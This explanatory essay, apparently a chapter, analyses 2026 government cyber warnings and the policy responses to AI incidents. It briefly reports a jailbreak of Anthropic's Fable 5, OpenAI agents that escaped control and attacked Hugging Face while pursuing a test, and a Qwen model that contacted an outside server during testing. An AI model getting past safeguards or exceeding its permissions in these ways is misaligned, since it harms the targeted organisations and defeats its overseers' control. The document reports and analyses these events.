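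Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could over time discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models, Nolan reported. Amazon's researchers did what governments want outside testers to do, but the next team to find a minor jailbreak may hesitate to report it because of what followed.

On the public evidence, a pause of a few days was defensible, even though the jailbreak was probably minor. Eighteen days without a published reason was much harder to defend, unless the government had evidence it has kept secret.

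### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. CyberScoop misreported the figure as 99.9 per cent, and the difference matters over repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With a 0.1 per cent chance per attempt, that falls to about 10 per cent. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Its monitoring might well notice someone who tried 100 times. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and Moussouris later complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

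The company also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both.
- It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the new safeguards, and send them its threat reports before publication.
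- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.
- It will work with officials and competitors towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

It promised round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks as well, and immediate temporary fixes for the most severe ones.

Early access alone might not have prevented the June crisis. The government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and Amazon still got past them within two days. The promise to notify officials could have made more difference. Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, but the White House heard of it from Jassy, and Amodei was already arguing against a request to withdraw the model when he gave his explanation. If Anthropic had called first and shared its comparison to other models, officials could at least have checked it.

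All four commitments are voluntary, though Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate. OpenAI had already delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Sam Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

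## What agencies tell the public, and how to read it

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not have to give a reason when he restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, because his letter went to one company that had to obey it. But agencies that want thousands of organisations to act voluntarily have to persuade them, usually without showing them the evidence. On 22 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

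### What shapes a warning

Warnings often rest partly on secret evidence. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in 2025, combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Readers of such a document can't tell whether a particular sentence is based on an intercepted message or a news article.

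Officials also have to be careful about which weaknesses and companies they name. If the NSA identified a weak encryption method before people had replaced it, attackers would know what to target. If officials name a company that reported a flaw in confidence, it may not report the next one. An agency's legal role also affects whom it addresses. The NSA oversees the security of America's classified and military networks, so it writes its advice for the people who run them, although anyone can read it.

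Agencies also issue warnings to make people act, and many organisations ignore routine advice. Agencies have urged them for years to replace encryption that quantum computers may one day break. IT Pro's *Confused by warnings?* cites a report that only 27 per cent of companies were on course to take the necessary precautions in time. Officials who have seen people ignore a calm notice have a reason to make the next one more urgent.

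Every signatory to a joint warning has to accept its wording. The June statement had signatories from five countries, including David Imbordino of the NSA and Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA. Outsiders don't know how they settled the text, but a vague word is easier to agree on than a number. An agency that expected trouble in three months could accept "months", and so could one that expected it in eighteen.

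### "Not years, it is months"

*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), by the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, says that AI will improve defence over time but is also increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. The leaders expected frontier models to "exceed current industry expectations" and then gave a timeframe of months. They didn't say whose expectations they meant or what would happen by the end of that period.

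Readers interpreted the Five Eyes statement in different ways. The Australian Signals Directorate's summary, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), has the mildest version, that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months, which is also in the joint text. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took the statement to mean that advanced hacking abilities would become broadly available to the public within the year. According to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, the Guardian went further and reported that models capable of taking down governments and businesses were months away. Gizmodo's headline, *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*, presented the warning as a prediction of catastrophes, not just of the ability to cause them. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland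 Security Committee, said the warning underscored what his committee had been hearing, that China was months or even weeks from matching American models.

A company that accepted the Australian summary would review its risk assessment more often, while one that believed Gizmodo might cancel summer leave, though both could cite the same sentence.

The agencies offered little evidence to help readers choose between these versions. CyberScoop noted that they didn't specifically cite secret sources, and NDTV noted that they named no company or model. They could have given readers something to check by adding a sentence about public evidence, such as the result of UK AISI's April test of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network.

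Security professionals who spoke to ClearanceJobs disagreed about the statement's tone. John Strand, who spent 15 years in the Five Eyes intelligence community and now owns a security company, said defenders were "horribly behind" in understanding how fast AI could move through an attack. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs called the statement "fear-mongering", saying that hackers already break into governments and businesses with ordinary software and that an AI agent would run the same attack another way. Both men thought AI could already do much of this work, but they disagreed about how much that changed. The statement gave only a date, so it couldn't settle the question.

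Events by early December supported the claim that serious attack abilities were spreading within months, but there was no public evidence of an AI attack that had taken down a government. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than three weeks after the warning. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 finished UK AISI's simulated attack once, which no model had done before April. In November the FBI warned about hackers using ARTEX.

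The agencies never defined an outcome, so that doesn't make their forecast right or wrong. They could have written, for example, that by 22 June 2027 anyone would very likely be able to download a model that finishes UK AISI's network in at least half its attempts. Readers could check that forecast on the day, and the agencies would have had to decide how sure they were when they wrote it.

### A forecast with probabilities

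The NCSC's 2025 assessment was clearer about likelihood. British government analysts use a published scale of probability terms, similar to the American scale in ICD 203. IT Pro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* and Startups Magazine report three of the assessment's judgements.

| Judgement | Term | Probability on the British scale |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers already use AI to support existing methods | Almost certainly | 95% or more |
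| This will increase the volume and impact of attacks by 2027 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, unless defences improve significantly | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |

The terms help only readers who know the scale. "Realistic possibility" means nearly even odds, though it may sound like a remote danger. The events are also loosely defined, so nobody can score the third judgement without deciding how much improvement is significant and how to measure vulnerability. Still, unlike the June statement, the terms let a hospital manager see that the NCSC was far more certain about what attackers were already doing than about critical systems in 2027.

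In November 2026, the NCSC announced that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure "within two years". This timeframe was for attacks on a particular kind of target, whereas the "months" in the June warning referred to what models would be able to do. The longer timeframe therefore doesn't show that the danger had receded.

### The encryption scare

The next big scare began before any agency had issued a warning. After a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in mid-November, cryptographers learned of a new AI finding about lattice-based encryption, which uses mathematical grids with many dimensions. Over the last weekend of the month, many of them appeared online as members of a new Cryptography Incident Review Group, without making its purpose clear. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) describes days of speculation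 that AI companies were hiding a discovery that could make modern cryptography useless.

One of four papers Anthropic published on 30 November describes an attack, found with unreleased Claude models, on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST published both in 2024 as post-quantum standards, meaning they should withstand quantum computers. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the attack requires a large quantum computer and beats earlier attacks only at key sizes far beyond any in use. At the sizes in use, it is much slower.

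A new attack can improve on the known one and rightly interest mathematicians, yet still be useless in practice. As an invented example, suppose the known attack takes 2^*n* steps against a key of size *n*, and the new one takes 2^(1000 + √*n*) steps. At *n* = 256, the known attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^1016. The new attack is faster only when *n* exceeds about 1,032, and even then it takes far too many steps to carry out.

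A printing error made the attack look far more practical than it was. NPR reported that it would need a quantum computer with at least "21000" qubits, the basic units of such a machine, and that this would take more atoms than the observable universe contains. A machine with 21,000 qubits wouldn't need that many atoms, so the number was almost certainly 2^1000, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, printed without its superscript. Someone who noticed only the printed figure would have thought a large future computer could carry out the attack.

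The NCSC advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026).

### Two statements on the same day

On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA published its own warning and a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, both texts mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies that affected the security of some cryptography in use, but their conclusions sounded quite different.

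| | NSA alone | NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | Industry and government generally |
| Source of danger | The AI discoveries together with quantum computing | Recent AI advances |
| Judgement | A "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" |
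| Advice | "Immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum encryption | Upgrade quickly, through joint work by industry and government |

The NSA had signed both of the statements that IT Pro contrasted when it reported that the US government saw no immediate threat but that "its own NSA disagrees".

Both judgements can be true. The joint statement ruled out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so there could still be an immediate threat to a few systems, or a widespread one in several years. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told IT Pro that the agencies were "answering different questions". In his view, the joint statement correctly described the danger to well-implemented encryption today, while the NSA was thinking of adversaries who collect encrypted messages now to read them later.

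He is right, but the agencies could have explained this themselves. They used the word "threat" in both texts but gave no probability or date in either. The joint phrase is also less reassuring than it seems, since a hurried reader may take "no immediate and widespread threat" to mean "no immediate threat".

Public reaction was mostly the opposite. Segal (2026) writes in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that Elon Musk declared older protocols "no longer secure" and that the price of bitcoin fell. The NSA did tell operators to find and remove several methods, including some widely used for websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. But it hadn't approved those methods for national security systems, and Matishak and Martin point out that it didn't say anyone had broken or weakened them. The agency even suggested a larger version of RSA, one of the older methods,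 as a stopgap.

Even some of the most careful coverage overstated the warning. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But he opened by writing that the government said models were getting closer to cracking the encryption behind "all of modern life", when the agencies had referred only to "some" cryptography.

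### Which discovery?

The agencies haven't said publicly whether they were referring to Anthropic's result. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, noted that the NSA didn't name the companies or the algorithms, or say whether the private disclosures went beyond what was already public.

The Wall Street Journal's report, carried in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, quotes an unnamed US official as saying that the NSA's warning concerned a different cryptographic discovery. The official wouldn't say which companies had made it.

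Several public details fit that answer. The NSA wrote of "companies" in the plural. It also left the lattice-based standards unchanged in its guidance and told people to adopt them, which would be odd advice if lattices were its main worry. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on "a big deal" and couldn't yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. He wrote this two days after Anthropic's papers became public.

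The warning very likely concerned something other than Anthropic's published attack. Confidence is only moderate, because the direct evidence comes from one anonymous official and Prince didn't say what he had been told.

### Stored data and Mosca's inequality

An adversary who records encrypted traffic can keep it until someone finds a way to read it. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA says adversaries are already doing it. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test for whether an organisation should worry. Data are at risk if

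*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* is the number of years until someone can break it.

Suppose a ministry sends messages that must stay secret for 10 years, needs 7 years to replace its encryption, and expects attackers to be able to break the old encryption in 12 years. Because 10 plus 7 is 5 more than 12, five years of messages are at risk, those sent between year 2 and year 7, even though nobody can break the encryption during that time. A message sent today stops being sensitive in year 10, two years before anyone can read it. But one sent in year 3 must stay secret until year 13, and an adversary who recorded it can read it in year 12.

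If an AI discovery shortens *z*, more of these messages are at risk.

| Years until the encryption can be broken (*z*) | 10 + 7 compared with *z* | Messages at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | One year less | None |
| 12 | Five years more | Those sent from year 2 to year 7 |
| 9 | Eight years more | Those sent from a year ago to year 7 |

With *z* at 9, the ministry can't protect all its messages even if it replaces its encryption tomorrow, because an adversary may already have some of them. Nothing would happen to an ordinary customer's bank account that week. The NSA could therefore truthfully say that the ministry faced a significant threat, and the three agencies could also be truthful in denying that the threat was immediate and widespread.

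The answer also changes with *x*. A login code that expires in a minute has an *x* of almost zero, so the sum is about 7, well below 12. Medical records may need to stay private for a patient's lifetime. With an *x* of 50, a hospital would be at risk even if it could replace its encryption in a day.

Deadlines put an upper limit on *y*. An executive order of June 2026 requires the most important systems to protect their key exchanges with post-quantum methods by 2030, according to Matishak and Martin. Other systems have until 2035. If meeting the 2030 deadline takes four years, the ministry's sum falls to 14, which is still more than 12.

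Nobody knows *z*. Segal says the usual assumption is that quantum code-breaking is five to ten years away. If it is ten years away, every message the ministry sends from now until it finishes the upgrade is at risk. AFCEA's *The Real Threat of Quantum to Cryptography* (2026) reports that speakers at an American intelligence conference in August thought quantum code-breaking would arrive sooner than previously expected. AI adds a different uncertainty. Outsiders can watch engineers build larger quantum computers, but a mathematical shortcut could appear suddenly. That is a reason to design systems so that people can replace an encryption method quickly, as the NSA and the cryptographers' review group both advised.

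Mosca's inequality is about secrecy, so it applies less directly to digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. An attacker who breaks a signature method can use forged signatures only from then on. But equipment that will rely on the same signature method for 20 years has a similar problem, because it may need replacing before the method fails. The NSA warned that some protections stay in equipment for its whole working life and that buying the wrong kind now could lead to expensive replacements.

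### Threat inflation and false reassurance

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Agencies have several reasons to do it. A committee is much more likely to ask why nobody predicted an attack than why an expected attack never came. A frightening threat can also help an agency win money and attention, and push organisations to take precautions they should have taken anyway. Even Swift, who accused the Five Eyes of fear-mongering, told ClearanceJobs that it would be "a win" if mentioning AI finally persuaded people to improve their security.

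Others may repeat a warning for their own purposes. Garbarino used the June statement to argue that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators needed access to advanced American models. In December, eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, backed the call for new encryption. Many of them sell cloud services that will handle much of the switch for smaller customers. The advice may still be good, but these companies also had a commercial reason to support it.

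Officials can also have reasons to reassure too much. They may want to prevent a run on a bank, avoid embarrassment over something they missed, or protect a company that reported a problem in confidence. They may also speak before the search is complete. An Australian minister read that there was "no evidence" of access to personal data in the Medicare breach while staff were still checking the logs. In the American joint statement, the agencies called the United States the "world leader in cybersecurity", which may reassure people but doesn't show how serious the discoveries are.

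Withholding details can cause both false alarm and false reassurance. The review group's unexplained website alarmed people for days about a result that threatened nobody's current security. Because the December statements lacked details, an organisation with long-lived secrets could wrongly conclude that it had nothing to worry about. Cryptographers had good reason to review the papers before publication, but they could have said earlier that the attack needed an impossibly large quantum computer.

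### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

How readily an agency should issue warnings depends on how much false alarms discourage organisations from acting on them. In an invented example, ten serious attacks are coming. One agency warns of nine of them but also raises many false alarms, and organisations act on 40 per cent of its warnings, preparing for 3.6 of the attacks on average. A more cautious agency warns of only six, but organisations act on 70 per cent of its warnings and prepare for 4.2 on average. The first agency would do better if organisations acted on more than about 47 per cent of its warnings.

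The best evidence on how false alarms affect the public comes from weather warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes caused more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. This fits the idea that people stop listening after false alarms, though the researchers measured only casualties, not whether people had ignored warnings.

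Research on hurricane evacuations is less worrying. For *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed South Carolina residents after officials had told them to evacuate for two hurricanes that struck farther north instead. The first false alarm was not a major factor in most people's decisions about the second storm. People may forgive a warning that was reasonable when officials gave it, especially if they can see that the storm was real and narrowly missed them.

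In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested whether false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost, with advice from a system whose false-alarm rate differed between groups. Very high and very low rates led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. When the advice included the probability of frost, participants followed it more often and made better decisions.

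That last result supports the NCSC's use of probability terms over the Five Eyes' use of "months", but weather is an imperfect guide to AI because people soon learn whether a hurricane has arrived. If companies fix their systems after a warning and no attack follows, nobody can easily tell whether the warning was false or the fixes worked. A spy who has stored encrypted messages also won't reveal when he becomes able to read them. Public trust in an agency may therefore not reflect how accurate its warnings were.

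### What to ask of a warning

An attack on a real company, a test result, a mathematical proof and a forecast can all lead to the same headline, so it helps to ask first what somebody saw. In June the Five Eyes gave a forecast but reported no observations. In December the agencies mentioned "discoveries" without describing them, so readers couldn't tell how serious they were.

The next step is to find out who saw the evidence and who only endorsed the advice. The eight companies that said they "strongly support" the government's guidance were endorsing its advice to replace old encryption. Their statement did not independently confirm the secret findings, some of which they may have supplied themselves. Anthropic's published attack is easier to judge because outside cryptographers read the papers and explained their views.

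A forecast such as "within two years" is useful only if readers know when the period starts and whether it refers to the first attempted attack on a power station or to a successful one. For encryption, they also need to know how long the information must stay secret, which the agency can't decide for every organisation.

Finally, a reader should ask how probable the agency thinks the event is and how good its evidence is. If the agency won't say, the reader can try several probabilities and see whether the decision changes. Even a 5 per cent chance that attackers will break an organisation's encryption within ten years is enough to justify listing where the organisation uses it. Replacing every medical scanner in a hospital two years early would need much stronger evidence. The NCSC made a similar distinction after the NSA's warning. It called for "urgent action" in its headline, but its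 chief executive, Richard Horne, told organisations with critical systems or valuable data to finish their highest-priority work by 1 January 2031 and recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

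## How public alarm becomes policy

American politicians responded to the AI incidents of 2026 with inquiries, a voluntary accord, a presidential task force and a series of bills. Several of the ideas were years old, though the timing makes nearly all of this activity look like a response to alarm. By early December, Congress had still passed no broad AI law.

### Four accounts of alarm

The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives the best-known explanation of how public alarm becomes policy. It describes three streams that mostly develop separately: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists are working on, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A crisis or an election can open a "policy window", a short period in which advocates can attach a proposal they already have to the new problem. If Kingdon is right,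 most proposals that appear after an incident should predate it, and their success should depend on politics as much as on the incident.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden events that move an issue up the political agenda. Under his definition, such an event is also fairly rare, and it either causes harm or suggests that greater harm could follow. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time, which leaves officials and companies little chance to prepare their version. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the reaction depended heavily on who was ready to use the event. Earthquakes had an organised community of scientists and engineers asking for new policies, which hurricanes largely lacked. On his account, an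 incident should bring a burst of attention and lobbying, but not necessarily a law.

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein argued that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, so each repetition of a claim makes it seem more plausible and leads to further repetition. Some people join in because they take other people's belief as evidence, while others have doubts but keep quiet to protect their reputations. Activists, officials and companies can start such a cascade deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that some of these campaigns do good, but they expected others to push governments into acting before anyone has checked the facts.

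A simple model with invented numbers shows how a crowd can agree on the wrong cause. Suppose AI did not cause an outage, and each person privately gets a hint about the cause that is right 60 per cent of the time. People speak in turn, hear everyone before them, and follow their own hint if the others cancel out. If the first two both blame AI, a third person whose hint points the other way still counts two hints against one and blames AI too, as does everyone after. The first two are both wrong in 16 per cent of cases and both right in 36 per cent. If they disagree, their hints cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. The crowd therefore blames AI in 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.36), or about 31 per cent of cases. Even if a thousand people agree, their agreement is no more evidence than the two hints that started it.

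In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins compared American warnings about cyberattacks with the case for invading Iraq, in which officials had asked the public to trust evidence it couldn't see. They thought contractors and agencies had a financial interest in the threat, and that officials lumped together different dangers, from vandalised websites to attacks on power grids. They recommended declassifying more evidence and treating each danger separately. If they are right, claims that nobody can check will come mostly from people who want money or powers.

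### Old bills in a new summer

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, is a good example of Kingdon's advocate with a proposal ready. On 1 May 2024, he and Republican Senator Thom Tillis introduced a bill on the "tracking and processing of security and safety incidents" involving AI. It went to the Commerce Committee the same day (LegiScan, *US SB4230*, 2024). IBM and a technology trade group praised the bill, and the endorsements published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2024) stress its use of voluntary standards. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

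Warner brought the idea back in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) repeats the 2024 bill's stated purpose word for word but is much tougher. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to give the NSA a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day while the model stayed available. Incident reporting would remain voluntary.

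Sen. Mark Warner unveiled this bill as part of a large package on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so he can't have drafted it in response to the admission. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) gives another reason for the date: he had made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign.

The date on the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, is similarly misleading. The printed text is dated 22 July, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had already circulated a 269-page draft in June that would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors. Someone who counted AI bills before and after OpenAI's admission would find an increase, and could easily conclude that the incident led to two bills that were already in progress.

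The AI Kill Switch Act looks much more like a response to the attack. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's admission and cited the attack as a reason. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusal. The sponsors also cited the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They introduced the bill more than a month before METR's investigators published their account of the attack. The sponsors named GPT-5.6 Sol as the model that had escaped, though most of the agents were running on a different one.

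Even here, one of the sponsors was already working on the subject. Moran's separate *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers to report incidents to the Commerce Secretary. Its text is dated 23 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. His office said at the time, in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, that the United States had no formal way to learn when something went wrong.

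More proposals followed in September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists a planned ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, and a bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler that would have NIST work out how to track and control agents. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). A year earlier, the two senators had proposed mandatory government testing of powerful models (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

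Shortly before the November midterm elections, Warner and two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) connects the bill with warnings from AI executives and with voters' anxiety. These may explain its timing, but Warner had been introducing AI safety bills for more than two years, and no official investigation had reported findings for the bill to address.

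On 24 September, Senator Warner planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety tests before companies release new models (Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). By 1 October, a Republican objection had blocked his AI safety bill, while his bills on health-care cybersecurity and on customer service at the tax agency had passed (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senators then left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

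Any of these bills that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current Congress. But the politics have changed in Warner's favour. WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors* (2026) describes him as the Intelligence Committee's incoming chairman, a post that goes to the majority party. The election may therefore help his bill more than the Hugging Face attack did, as Kingdon would expect.

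### Inquiries, an accord and a task force

Hawley also opened a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack plainly prompted this inquiry, since it is the inquiry's subject.

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry may not have been a response to the attack, although the public learned of it during the alarm. An official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the commission had started it before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

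President Trump had been resisting the alarm. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI, and his counterparts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. Two days later, WLRN reports, Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when industry leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them.

On 29 September Trump hosted executives at the White House, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Seven AI companies had also made voluntary promises at President Biden's White House in July 2023, including outside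 testing of their models.

Five days after the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. He said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). He has never said that the incidents persuaded him. The timing suggests that the summer's alarm helped produce both the accord and the force, but his dispute with the executives and the approaching elections could have had the same effect.

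At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the charter leaves industry mainly responsible for managing risk. The force is to recommend improvements "under existing authorities", according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

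That is in tension with the force's work on incident reporting. According to MeriTalk, Jay Clayton, who leads the force, said on 17 October that a reporting process was a central priority and that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". He was considering making reporting compulsory, but a duty with real penalties would probably require Congress to pass a law, and the charter points the force towards powers the government already has.

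Clayton has argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy evidently disagree. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the main federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers could also be liable if they knew an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions (MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*).

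The force's report is due around 1 February 2027, 120 days after the announcement, though the White House can extend the force's work or move it to another agency. The Justice Department has since made its own AI task force the main point of contact with Clayton's group (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

| Decision (2026) | Was there an earlier version of the idea? | Did a published official finding come first? |
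|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Commerce had used export law to cut off two models in June | No, only OpenAI's admission |
| Senate inquiry, September | No, it concerns the attack itself | No, but OpenAI and METR had published reports |
| FTC inquiry, confirmed 30 September | It reportedly began before OpenAI's admission | None known |
| White House accord, 29 September | Yes, the promises of 2023 | None known |
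| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | In part: David Sacks had been Trump's AI czar | No, the force has to produce the findings |
| Compulsory incident reporting, under consideration | Yes, California's law and Moran's June bill | In part: the State Department had confirmed the visa applications |
| Warner, Schatz and Kim's bill, before the midterms | Yes, Warner's bills of 2024 and July 2026 | None known |

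Most of the ideas in the table are old, which supports Kingdon. The last column partly supports Kuran and Sunstein's fear that governments act before anyone has checked the facts. Politicians had no official explanation in July, but they weren't reacting to a rumour. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and both companies had matching records of the attack.

The attack also fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, it suggested that worse could follow, and most officials learned who was responsible when the public did. An organised community was also ready to use it. On 16 September more than a dozen groups wrote to Senate leaders that the summer's incidents made binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits necessary. They added that it "should now be clear" that advanced AI posed catastrophic and plausibly existential risks, in a letter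 published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The incidents showed that companies could lose control of agents for days. It is much more doubtful that the incidents made an existential risk clear, since nobody died and the agents were trying to pass a test.

### Putting the November outages to use

By November, officials already had many proposals they could attach to an incident. They tied the FAA's ground stop to their request for more air traffic control funding, which Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had been making since 2025. The outage only partly supports that request. The network still relied on old copper lines, but the trouble began when a contractor installed new equipment as part of an upgrade. More money for upgrades wouldn't have prevented it without better checks on the installation.

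Warner used the outages to promote his July bill, but he was careful about their cause. In WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*, he blamed rushed patching for many of them but said that the FAA's had come from physical work on its fibre lines. He also told WVTF that he had spoken to experts at JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA. He had less support for his claim that "if you'd had a rule-based system in place, we would have warned people." The bill would give the NSA a model 21 days before its release, but that wouldn't tell a bank's customers which patch was about to fail. The bill's better system for sharing information about software flaws might have helped some companies plan their repairs.

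On 18 November Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned Clayton in a letter that AI-enabled threats were "rapidly escalating". They had asked him for a national AI safety and cyber strategy a month earlier, so the outages gave them a second occasion to make that request. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America's Cyber Defenses* (2026), they cited flaws that AI had found in PHP, data breaches at Japanese companies, AI disrupting banks, and a Chinese Qwen model that had tried to contact a server in China during a test.

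The senators' list resembles the threat inflation that Brito and Watkins describe. A software flaw, a data breach and a blocked connection in a laboratory are different problems, and listing them together makes each seem like evidence for the others. But the senators also said that the Qwen episode didn't establish deliberate malice, a caveat that people inflating a threat usually leave out.

The theory that rogue AI had caused the outages spread much as Kuran and Sunstein's cascade model describes. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on an unnamed expert's guess, and headline writers made it sound like a finding. Duffy had said a day earlier that there was "no possible way" the FAA's AI planning tool was involved. But the theory didn't lead to a policy. Warner and Clayton both rejected it, even though endorsing it would have given Warner an easy argument for regulation. The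 model explains that week's headlines better than it explains what officials did.

### The pressure to sound calm

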